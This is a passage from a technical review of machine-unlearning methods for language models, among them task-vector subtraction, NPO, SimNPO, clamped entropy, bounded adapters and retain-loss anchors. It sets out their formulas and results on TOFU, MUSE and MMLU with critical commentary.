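A model can also move away from bad examples without any ascent. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first fine-tune a copy of the model to be good at the unwanted task, using ordinary gradient descent. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original model:

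θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

They chose the scale λ using held-out data. To make GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic, they fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector. They scored 1,000 outputs from the edited model with a toxicity classifier and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

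| Method | Outputs classed as toxic | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic text | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10^10 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent does best on the first measure, but its perplexity of more than 10^10 is far worse than random guessing. A model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000, whereas this model gave almost no probability to the words that actually came next. Its average toxicity score also rose from 0.06 to 0.45 even though the classifier flagged no outputs, perhaps because the classifier couldn't sensibly score gibberish.

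If the fine-tuning consists of one descent step of size η, the task vector is −η∇L, and subtracting λ times that vector adds λη∇L to the weights, which is one step of gradient ascent. The two methods diverge over more steps. As fine-tuning continues, the copy fits the toxic text better and its gradients shrink, so the task vector stops growing much. Subtraction then moves the intact model once, by a limited distance, whereas ascent keeps recalculating its direction at increasingly damaged weights. The scale λ acts as an anchor, and developers can try several values without retraining.

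Ilharco and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They tried to remove its ability on eight image-recognition tasks while preserving its accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. In the largest version, gradient ascent cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 3.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 16.3%. Subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 19.0%, but left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%. Adding a random vector of the same size in each layer also left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%, so subtraction did no more harm there than a random change of equal size. A gentler ascent run might have done better, though the CIFAR-10 experiments suggest it would be hard to find.

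Subtraction worked less well in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), which reports that subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Llama-2-7B did not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning on toxic text, which also changes weights that other tasks use, so subtracting the vector affects those tasks too. Removing the components that the vector shared with those of unrelated fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics books, fixed much of the problem. Subtracting a task vector changes the weights by a limited amount, but that change can still harm other abilities.

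### Extrapolating away from a model that memorises

Huang and colleagues developed the idea further in 2026, proposing to replace gradient ascent altogether. Their method starts by training the original model, θ_ref, to memorise the forget set even more thoroughly, with a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on retained data close to the original ones. The result is a memorisation model, θ_mem. The final model lies on the other side of the original:

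θ_for = θ_ref + α(θ_ref − θ_mem)

This is task-vector subtraction with α as the scale. The main addition is the KL penalty, which should keep the vector from picking up changes that affect retained data. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the results depended on α as follows:

| α | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with correct answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.631 | 0.981 |
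| 1 | 0.018 | 0.636 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.641 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.642 | 0.902 |

The best version, which averages successive forget models during training, reached a forget quality of 0.068 and a utility of 0.653. Plain task-vector subtraction had a forget quality of 0.007, even lower than gradient ascent's 0.014, but it preserved answers about retained authors much better.

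These results are good evidence that extrapolation avoids collapse, since even α = 8 left utility above its original level. They are weaker evidence that it improves forgetting, because the best forget quality is only just above the 0.05 threshold and three existing methods in the same comparison, including DPO, scored 0.054. The original model already reproduced almost all of the forget set, with an overlap of 0.985, so further memorisation could add little, which may be why the method needed an α as large as 4.

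Huang and colleagues prove that training by descent converges without collapse, but their theorem covers only the memorisation model, not the extrapolated one. The extrapolation relies on the approximation that a well-trained network's outputs change in proportion to small changes in its weights. This approximation gets worse as α grows, and the fall in retained-author overlap at α = 8 is consistent with that. Extrapolation cannot diverge on its own as ascent does, because α limits how far the model moves. But choosing α by forget quality still requires a retrained model for comparison.

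## Forget losses that weaken as the example becomes unlikely

Gradient ascent keeps pushing at almost full strength after the unwanted text has become unlikely. Several newer forget losses push less as the text becomes less likely, and related methods limit the weights or choose which tokens to push. These methods usually slow the collapse, but few work well without another anchor.

### Unlikelihood training

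In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

This loss has a lower bound of zero, reached when p is zero, and grows without limit as p approaches one. Its gradient with respect to the unwanted token's logit is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood |
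|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Gradient ascent starts gently on text that the model has memorised and pushes hardest once the text is nearly gone. Unlikelihood does the reverse.

Every other logit j rises by ηp·p_j/(1 − p). Each logit therefore changes by the amount it would if the loss penalised p itself, divided by 1 − p, so the two losses are almost identical for a rare token. The squeezing effect remains, because the other logits still rise in proportion to their probabilities.

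Even with the lower bound, training has no stopping point, because p reaches zero only if the logits become infinite. But progress becomes much slower as p falls. With two tokens and small steps, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas gradient ascent takes about the same number of steps for both.

Welleck and colleagues also trained the model on the correct next word at each position, so their full objective included a target.

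### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to replace gradient ascent. Its push against an unwanted answer weakens as the answer's probability falls further below its starting value. They derived NPO from DPO, whose loss compares the changes in log-probability of a preferred and a rejected answer. An unlearning request supplies only a rejected answer, the text to be forgotten, so they dropped the preferred answer's term.

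Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The remaining loss is

L = −(2/b) log σ(−b log r) = (2/b) log(1 + r^b)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and b is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^b/(1 + r^b)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With b = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is still about 0.76 when log r has fallen to −5. It is 0.24 at −20 and about 0.00009 at −100. A larger b makes the weight fall sooner, to 0.013 at −5 when b = 1. As b approaches zero, r^b approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

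Since r compares the probabilities of whole answers, the fading depends on answer length. A log r of −100 means that a typical token has 37% of its original probability in a 100-token answer, but is about 500 million times less likely than before in a five-token answer. With the same b, NPO may therefore stop pushing on a long passage while the model can still recite much of it, and keep pushing on a short answer long after the model has stopped producing it.

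### Slower divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove how much the weight slows the drift in logistic regression, a linear model with a yes-or-no output. Their theorem assumes that the n forget examples do not outnumber the features, are linearly independent, and are nearly orthogonal, with pairwise inner products no larger than a constant divided by n. It also assumes that the examples and starting weights are bounded in size and, for NPO, that the step size η is at most 1.

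Under these conditions, NPO shifts the logits on the forget examples by an amount proportional to √n·log(cηt/n + 1) after t steps, where c stays between two positive constants. The shift grows logarithmically with the number of steps, rather than linearly as in gradient ascent.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that one unit of training at full weight lowers log r by 1. Applying the NPO weight continuously then gives:

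| Units of training | Fall in log r, gradient ascent | Fall in log r, NPO with b = 0.1 | Fall in log r, NPO with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 9.9 |

NPO slows the divergence but doesn't end it. The weight is positive for every r above zero, and the logarithm in the theorem has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some divergence may be unavoidable when the aim is to reverse earlier training.

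The theorem covers only movement on the forget examples, not damage to anything else. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while most experiments use AdamW, which can undo some of the gradient's fading.

### How well NPO works on TOFU

On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO was far more stable than gradient ascent. When forgetting 1% of the authors, three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality with competitive utility. At 5%, only NPO-based methods exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, only the version of NPO that also trained on retained data stayed above the threshold while keeping most of its utility.

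The same version also passed at 20% and 30%. At 50% its forget quality was only about 0.001. After Zhang and colleagues gave the retained data more weight, it passed at 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55. Forget quality also levelled off instead of collapsing after a brief peak. Their learning rate fell steadily after the first epoch, which probably helped, but gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule.

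Other teams have had less success with NPO. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025), plain NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5% task. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tested NPO with a KL penalty on retained data. On the same task with Llama-2-7B, utility fell from 0.63 to 0.53 and forget quality was only about 0.00005. These results don't directly contradict the original ones, because the teams used different settings, including b and the number of epochs, but they suggest that NPO needs more tuning than the first paper implied.

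### Whether NPO is more than early stopping

For a single forget example and small steps of plain gradient descent, the NPO weight changes only the speed of training, so a developer could get the same result by stopping gradient ascent early. With many examples, the weights differ between examples, so they also change the path the model's parameters take.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that NPO takes a better path than gradient ascent. They trained small classifiers to forget 200 synthetic examples while preserving their predictions on 1,000 others, and chose each method's learning rate by grid search. Without using the retained examples, NPO achieved a better trade-off than gradient ascent between matching a retrained model on the forget set and on the retain set. The comparison is fairly good because it covers the whole trade-off, not just one stopping point.

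*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* examines the weights that such a loss gives to examples as a language model unlearns them. During a run of about 60 steps, the average weight fell rapidly from 1 to nearly 0, which resembles early stopping. But the examples with larger weights also tended to be those whose updates had little effect on retained data. This selection was imperfect, because many of these examples contributed little to forgetting, and some examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did considerable harm.

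The paper therefore applies the weight to each token separately, comparing the token's current probability with its probability under the reference model. The push on a token then fades as that token becomes unlikely, regardless of the rest of the answer. The following results are for the 5% TOFU task. The extraction scores measure how strongly the model still encodes a text.

| Model | Method | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Utility | Forget quality |
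|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 10^−14 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.00005 |
| Llama-2-7B | Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 10^−14 |
| Phi-1.5 | Before unlearning | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 10^−13 |
| Phi-1.5 | NPO | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.0004 |
| Phi-1.5 | Token-wise NPO | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The comparison is reasonably fair because one team ran and tuned every method with the same KL penalty. Token-wise weighting removed more of the forget set and preserved more of everything else on both models. But on Llama-2-7B, its forget quality was no better than before unlearning. Complete erasure gives the best extraction score but not the best forget quality.

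### SimNPO and the reference model

Fan and colleagues, who introduced a simpler version of NPO called SimNPO later in 2024, argued that the reference model is a poor guide to how strongly to push the model away from each example. Every example starts with r = 1, so NPO initially gives a weight of 1 to both a passage the model has memorised and one it has barely learned. The weights can't prevent excessive forgetting in the first steps because they are all still close to 1. Fan and colleagues also objected to how NPO treats answers of different lengths.

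SimNPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. If g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the loss in its simplest form is (2/b) log(1 + g^b). Apart from a factor for length, the weight is 2g^b/(1 + g^b). With b = 0.7, the weight is 0.96 for a memorised answer with g = 0.9 and 0.33 for an unfamiliar one with g = 0.1. As with NPO, the loss has a lower bound and the push fades without reaching zero.

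The results for SimNPO are mixed. Zhou and colleagues compared it with NPO on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books, and added training on retained data to both methods. On the books, both methods erased nearly all the unwanted knowledge, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 69.4 to 52.7 with SimNPO and to 10.6 with NPO. On the news articles, SimNPO preserved slightly more retained knowledge than NPO but erased much less of what the model was meant to forget. The score for verbatim recall of the articles fell from 56.3 to 35.3 with SimNPO and to zero with NPO.

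SimNPO did worse on TOFU in *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026). The average probability of the answers it was meant to forget stayed around 0.85, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for retrained models. That run used default settings, so the result may only show that the defaults were too weak for the task.

### Clamped entropy

The August 2026 method BLADE uses a forget loss whose gradient does reach zero. Instead of lowering the probability of a particular token, it raises the entropy of the model's prediction, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the largest possible entropy is log V. The loss at each position in the forgotten text is

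max(0, τ log V − H)

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set τ to 0.7, so once the entropy at a position reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss and its gradient there are exactly zero. NPO and unlikelihood have no such finite stopping point.

The loss lies between zero and τ log V. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also prove a bound on its gradient, assuming that the logits stay within fixed limits and that the weights have limited influence on them. Under the same assumptions, the loss and gradient of gradient ascent are bounded too, so the gradient bound does little to distinguish the two methods. The advantage over gradient ascent is the point at which the loss stops pushing the model away from the example.

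Clamped entropy also gives the model a target instead of only something to avoid, but the target is odd. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 70% of the maximum entropy is the entropy of an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. A normal model would be far less uncertain than that in the middle of a sentence about someone's parents.

BLADE scored higher than the other methods on all three TOFU tasks with Llama-3.2-1B, but the score favours complete erasure because it combines utility with low probability and low word overlap on the forgotten answers. On the 5% task, BLADE scored 0.800 with an overlap of 0.05, while the retrained model scored 0.676 with an overlap of 0.38. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also adjusted BLADE's learning rate and its limit on retained loss for different benchmarks, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

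BLADE also confines training to low-rank adapters, repeatedly trains on retained data and raises a penalty when the loss on that data exceeds a limit. An ablation on the Harry Potter task, using one random seed, gives some idea of how much each part contributes:

| Version | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy loss with no clamp (τ = 1) | 0.604 | 0.780 |
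| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No penalty for exceeding the retained-loss limit | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as the forget loss | 0.662 | 0.009 |

Removing the clamp did much less harm than removing the adapters or the penalty, so those two anchors seem to provide most of the protection. In the last two rows, gradient ascent scored low because it destroyed the retained knowledge, while NPO preserved that knowledge but scored low because it forgot almost nothing, with a verbatim recall score of 0.997.

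NPO may have failed partly because the passages were long, up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, log r reaches −100 once a typical token has lost about 5% of its probability. With b = 0.1, the push would have almost vanished by then. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also chose the other settings for the entropy loss rather than for NPO, so this is not a fair test of NPO in general.

### Mixing in normal answers

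*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) kept gradient ascent but combined each forget example with K − 1 "normal" ones. For TOFU, these were similar examples from the retain set, or safe replies such as "I don't know" if none was similar enough.

A smoothing rate s sets the coefficients in the mixture. The forget example gets a coefficient of −(1 − s(K − 1)/K), and each normal example gets −s/K. A negative coefficient means gradient ascent, and a positive one means ordinary training. With K = 4 and s = −4, the forget example has a coefficient of −4 and each of the three normal examples has +1. With s = 0.4, the coefficients are −0.7 and −0.1, so training also pushes the model away from the normal examples.

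This method doesn't bound the loss, the gradient or the weights, although its name suggests a softened loss. With a negative rate, it pushes the model away from the forget example more strongly than plain gradient ascent does. If anything stabilises training, it is the addition of positive examples. Similarly, the formula for the best rate picks the mixture of gradients that gives the smallest overall update. However, Pang and colleagues fixed the rate at the start of training, so they couldn't use the formula directly.

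They tested nine nonzero rates when forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors, a task on which plain gradient ascent had not collapsed. On OPT-2.7B, the best rates raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405 and slightly lowered utility. Forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.097 on Phi-1.5 but stayed at 0.007 on Llama-2-7B, well below the 0.05 threshold.

The comparison favours the new method, because it compares the best result from nine rates with a single result for each baseline. The smaller gain is also nearly meaningless, because with 40 questions the test statistic can change only in steps of 1/40, and the p-values 0.054 and 0.097 are one step apart. The result on OPT-2.7B is more substantial, but it supports adding good examples more than it supports smoothing.

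### Bounding the adapter weights

Garg and colleagues leave the forget loss unchanged and use bounded adapters to limit the weights. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds a matrix product AB^T to the frozen weights. Garg and colleagues instead add φ(AB^T), where φ applies a bounded function, either tanh or sin(100x), to every entry. They do this only in the feedforward layers, where they found that weights and gradients grew fastest. The method requires adapters because applying φ to the original weights would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

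This limits each entry of the update to between −1 and 1, but the cross-entropy on the forget set can still grow very high. The limit on the weights is also loose, since an update to a 2,000 by 8,000 matrix could have a total size (the square root of the sum of squares) of 4,000.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on Phi-1.5, forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors. All the methods below also trained on retained data.

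| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with ordinary adapters | 10^−15 | 0.28 |
| Gradient ascent with tanh adapters | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent with sine adapters | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Entropy maximisation with ordinary adapters | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The tanh result adds to the evidence that bounding the adapters helps. But tanh and sine have the same limits, and the sine adapters did much better, so bounding can't be the whole explanation. The more complicated updates that a high-frequency sine allows may matter as much as the bound.

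The claimed advantage over earlier methods is less convincing. Garg and colleagues describe an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline, but their table includes the entropy method, which reached 0.79. They also took most of the baseline results from other papers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text gives forget quality of 0.85 to 0.92, while the corresponding table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

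### Choosing which tokens to forget

All these methods can still push the model away from harmless words. In "her father was an occupational therapist", only the last two words are private, but a loss on the whole answer also penalises "father was an". Zhou and colleagues separate unwanted words from general ones before training. They either ask ChatGPT to label the words, or hide each word from DistilBERT, a small language model, and treat it as general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly.

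With NPO restricted to the unwanted words, utility on the 5% TOFU task still fell by 74%. The model also became worse at predicting the general words, even though the loss no longer penalised them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on the general words, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

They then replaced NPO with a loss on the unwanted tokens' logits. If d is the average fall in those logits relative to the reference model, the loss is (2/b) log(1 + e^(−bd)), which can't go below zero. The push has a weight of 2/(1 + e^(bd)), so it fades as d grows. Unlike a loss on probability, this loss lowers the unwanted logit without directly raising the others, which removes the squeezing effect in a free table of logits.

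In principle, training could reduce the logit loss without making the model forget anything, by lowering every logit by the same amount, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training on the general words wouldn't prevent this, since its loss depends only on probabilities. The TOFU results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in practice. On Llama-2-7B, the full method had a forget quality above 0.9 when forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and kept about 70% utility on the hardest task.

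Zhou and colleagues also gave the word labels to gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, which makes the TOFU comparison fairer. The labels generally improved the utility of those three methods, but Zhou and colleagues' full method still had the advantage of positive training on the general words.

On MUSE, where the forget sets are much larger, Zhou and colleagues also ran four methods without any retained data:

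| Method | Retained knowledge, news | Retained knowledge, books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.6 | 69.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Logit loss with training on general words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three of these methods use a loss that has a lower bound and pushes less as the example becomes unlikely, and one of them also trains on the harmless words in the forget set. All three still lost almost everything they were meant to keep on the benchmark. When training also included retained data, they kept scores of 42 to 46 on the news articles and 11 to 53 on the books.

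## Retained data and penalties for drifting from the original model

Even a bounded forget loss doesn't protect a model's other knowledge by itself, so most practical methods add a second term that penalises changes on text the model should keep. This anchor prevents much of the damage, but it directly protects only the text developers include, and it can stop the forgetting too early.

### What the added term constrains

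The simplest version adds ordinary training on retained text:

L = L_f + λ E[−log p(y|x)]

Here L_f is the forget loss, E is an average over retained prompts x and their correct continuations y, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The other common version replaces the correct continuation with the reference model's whole distribution, q:

L = L_f + λ E[D(q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))]

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes training on retained data and penalizing drift from the original model as additions to gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), because neither forget loss is designed to protect retained data.

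L_f lowers the unwanted token's logit at each position in the forget text. At each position in the retained text, the retain loss raises the correct token's logit by ηλ(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit j by ηλp_j. The KL penalty instead changes each logit by ηλ(q_j − p_j). This change is zero at the start of training, when p equals q, and pulls the model back toward the original only once it has drifted.

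The two versions also respond to different changes. In the earlier four-word example, the model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose unlearning swapped the probabilities of "the" and "that". On a retained sentence that continues with "all", the retain loss would stay at 0.8, but the KL divergence would rise from zero to 0.35. In a large retain set, other sentences would continue with "the", and training on them would correct the swap, so the difference matters most when retained data are scarce.

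Papers differ in how they order the two distributions in the KL penalty. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) puts the original model first, as above, which penalises the current model for giving low probability to tokens the original was confident about. Zhang and colleagues put the current model first, which penalises new probability on tokens the original rarely predicted. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compared a KL penalty with a plain retain loss, using NPO to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Judging by the gradients, both helped preserve other knowledge, but the KL penalty had the stronger effect. The paper recommends it as the default.

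Neither term directly limits the answers to forget prompts. Prompts outside both sets are protected only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for them as for retained text. A KL penalty on the forget prompts would push the model back towards the unwanted answers. Some earlier work instead maximised the divergence on those prompts, but Zhang and colleagues found that output was fluent when the divergence stayed moderate and stable, and gibberish when it grew explosively.

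### Gradient ascent with retained data

Zhang and colleagues added a retain loss to gradient ascent on TOFU. The model then correctly described the books of an author it was meant to remember. It also named George Washington as the first president, but continued with a string of words such as "narrator" and "narrative". When asked about the parents of an author it was trained to forget, it still answered "narr narr narr".

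Even with a retain loss, the combined objective has no minimum, because log p on the forget set can still fall without limit. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss for as long as the network can treat forget and retain prompts differently.

TOFU's utility score doesn't capture this failure because it includes no questions about forgotten authors. In *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a paper on unlearning without retained data, gradient ascent with a retain loss left utility at 0.625, almost the same as the original 0.63. But when asked for a forgotten author's date of birth, the model repeated a Cyrillic token about 60 times.

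A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, gradient ascent with a KL penalty still reduced utility to zero when used to forget 5% or 10% of the authors in the dataset, on both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B.

An entry in an unlearning competition at SemEval, a series of shared language-processing tasks, had similar problems. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, weighted gradient ascent at 0.2 and the KL penalty at 1. Their model scored 22.9% on MMLU, a broad four-option test of knowledge, which is below both the organisers' threshold of 37.1% and the 25% expected from guessing. Its combined score on the unlearning tasks was zero, and it came 15th of 24.

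The model scored 0.824 out of 1 for resisting attempts to identify its training data, which Lai and Chen consider evidence of successful forgetting. A model that predicts all text badly could also score well on that measure. The MMLU result is hard to interpret too, because they used a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion and give no score from before unlearning. The score of zero is a harmonic mean of 12 scores, so one failure could have caused it.

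Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, found the opposite problem when they tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Remaining Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 38.3 | 60.2% |
| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8% |
| NPO with KL penalty | 33.6 | 59.5% |

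The KL penalty preserved general knowledge, but also most of what the model was meant to forget. The same thing happened when Yang and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from another model. Gradient ascent alone reduced both the biology score and MMLU to about chance, and adding the KL penalty left both within a point of their original values. They tried several settings for each method and reported the best result, so the failure probably doesn't come from one poor choice of penalty weight.

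### Choosing the weight

A retain loss can improve forgetting as well as utility. Zhang and colleagues combined one with NPO to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, and tested retain-loss weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Utility rose with every increase, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and fell at 5.

They had expected the retain loss to improve utility, but were surprised that it also improved forgetting. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model resembles a retrained one, which answers in the right form but gets the names wrong. This is a conjecture, but it fits the way TOFU measures forget quality, since a model that produces gibberish is also unlike a retrained one. At a retain loss weight of 5, the NPO term may have become too weak by comparison.

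The weight mainly changes the balance between the two terms, not the size of the steps, because the AdamW optimiser rescales the updates. The best balance depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 to forget half the authors and 12 to forget 90% of them.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that no fixed weight suits all of training, because retained text is harder to protect at some stages than at others. BLADE therefore adjusts the weight after each step. If the retain loss exceeds its limit, the weight rises in proportion to the excess. If the loss is below the limit, the weight falls, but much more slowly, so one violation leaves the retained data more strongly protected for a long time.

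### Where forgetting stops

In July 2026, Yin and colleagues analysed where training with a retain loss settles. At a minimum of the combined objective, the forget and retain gradients cancel:

∇L_f = −λ∇L_r

A push that weakens as the unwanted answer becomes less likely can stop too early. Suppose, as a simplified case, that some retained text shares phrasing with the unwanted answer, so training on it raises an unwanted token's logit with a constant strength of 0.05. Unlikelihood training lowers that logit with a strength of p, the token's probability, so the two forces balance when p is 0.05. Gradient ascent lowers it with a strength of 1 − p, which grows as p falls, so the retained text never stops the logit from falling.

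Yin and colleagues looked for this effect in 14 unlearning methods at three model sizes, using the same margin between the right token and the strongest wrong one as in their gradient ascent experiment. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the average margin on forgotten authors stayed above that of a retrained model. In the one exception, the model had lost its general abilities. Yin and colleagues call this pattern the margin cliff.

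The proof by Yin and colleagues uses the fact that if the right token has probability p, no wrong token can have a probability above 1 − p, so the margin is at least log(p/(1 − p)). If retained data keep the average of this lower bound above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's average margin must stay above it too. The proof assumes that retained data have this effect. Yin and colleagues give a reason to expect it for losses whose push fades, but not for the other methods. They expect the effect to be stronger when the forget and retain sets overlap more. On TOFU, about 44% of the word pairs in the forget set also appear in the retain set.

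The measurements are better established than the explanation. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the average of log(p/(1 − p)) was high enough to guarantee a gap. But weak training settings could also cause a gap, and some of the models had forgotten very little. One scored 0.89 on an average of four measures of remaining knowledge, where zero means complete forgetting. If the balance of forces is responsible, training for longer with the same objective wouldn't close the gap.

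### How easily forgotten answers return

A model that has barely suppressed an answer may need only a small weight change to produce it again. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set and tested it on others. All 14 methods were vulnerable, and models whose margins ended further above the retrained model's generally recovered more of the forgotten answers.

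Their main measure, word overlap with the correct answers, is hard to interpret on its own. The attacked models averaged 0.41, but in other comparisons on TOFU, retrained models scored about 0.4 without any attack. Hu and colleagues ran a more informative test, which included a retrained model as a control. They fine-tuned each model on 40 of 400 forget examples and measured the rise in the average probability of the correct answers:

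| Model | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations | 0.67 |

The retrained model had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so its rise of 0.05 measures how much a model learns from the 40 examples alone. Most of the rise for NPO and RMU probably came from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

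BLADE is also vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that BLADE removes just enough of the forget text to meet its objective and leaves no safety margin.

Yin and colleagues propose a short extra training stage called margin calibration. Its forget loss depends on the gap between the current margin and the retrained model's margin, so the push stays strong even after the unwanted token has become unlikely. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions limits the damage. Margin calibration reduced recovery for all 14 methods, but average utility on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when they scored both sets of models the same way. The drop was less severe on MMLU, where 11 of the 14 methods stayed within three percentage points of their earlier accuracy on the two larger models. The calibrated models also went far past their target. On the smallest model, their margins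 averaged about 31 below the retrained model's.

Margin calibration normally requires a retrained model. A version that uses the original model instead was almost as resistant to fine-tuning but reduced average utility further, to 0.07.

### When retained data are missing or unrepresentative

Developers may not have the data that these methods need. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that storage, privacy or access restrictions often make the complete retain set unavailable. Collecting a substitute delays each deletion. *CURaTE* (2026) lists a retain set of 3,800 examples for TOFU alone. Hu and colleagues add that any selected retain set can bias the model towards the set's subject matter.

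A common substitute combines text close to the forgotten subject with general text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses other invented authors as the close text for TOFU and harmless academic papers as the close text for hazardous science, along with Wikipedia articles for general knowledge. Close examples are hard to choose because similarity of subject isn't the only thing that matters. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier findings that when a model unlearns answers to some questions, its answers to questions with a similar grammatical form suffer most.

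The type of retained text may matter more than the amount. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing closely related retained text with Wikipedia articles lowered scores on related knowledge by about two points with a retain loss and one point with a KL penalty. *RA$^2$* (2026) reduced a set of 500 Wikipedia examples to 25, repeating examples more often so that the model saw the same total number. MMLU accuracy varied between 52.9% and 56.6% with no steady decline, and was 56.0% with the smallest set. This suggests that a few examples can protect general ability, at least with this method, but results on topics near the forgotten material were less consistent.

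*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested a larger mismatch between retained and test data by training on retained questions about language science and testing on social science, and then the reverse. After four successive tasks, its method averaged 0.814 on a combined unlearning score, while the alternatives averaged at most 0.693. Retained data can therefore protect performance on a different subject, though how well depends heavily on the unlearning method.

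### Unlearning without retained data

SHRED, Hu and colleagues' method, uses the ordinary words inside the forget text as its anchor. It first runs the original model on each passage and ranks the tokens by probability. Names, dates and other specific facts tend to have lower probabilities than grammar and common phrases, even in text the model has memorised. By default, SHRED treats the least likely half of the tokens as the ones to forget.

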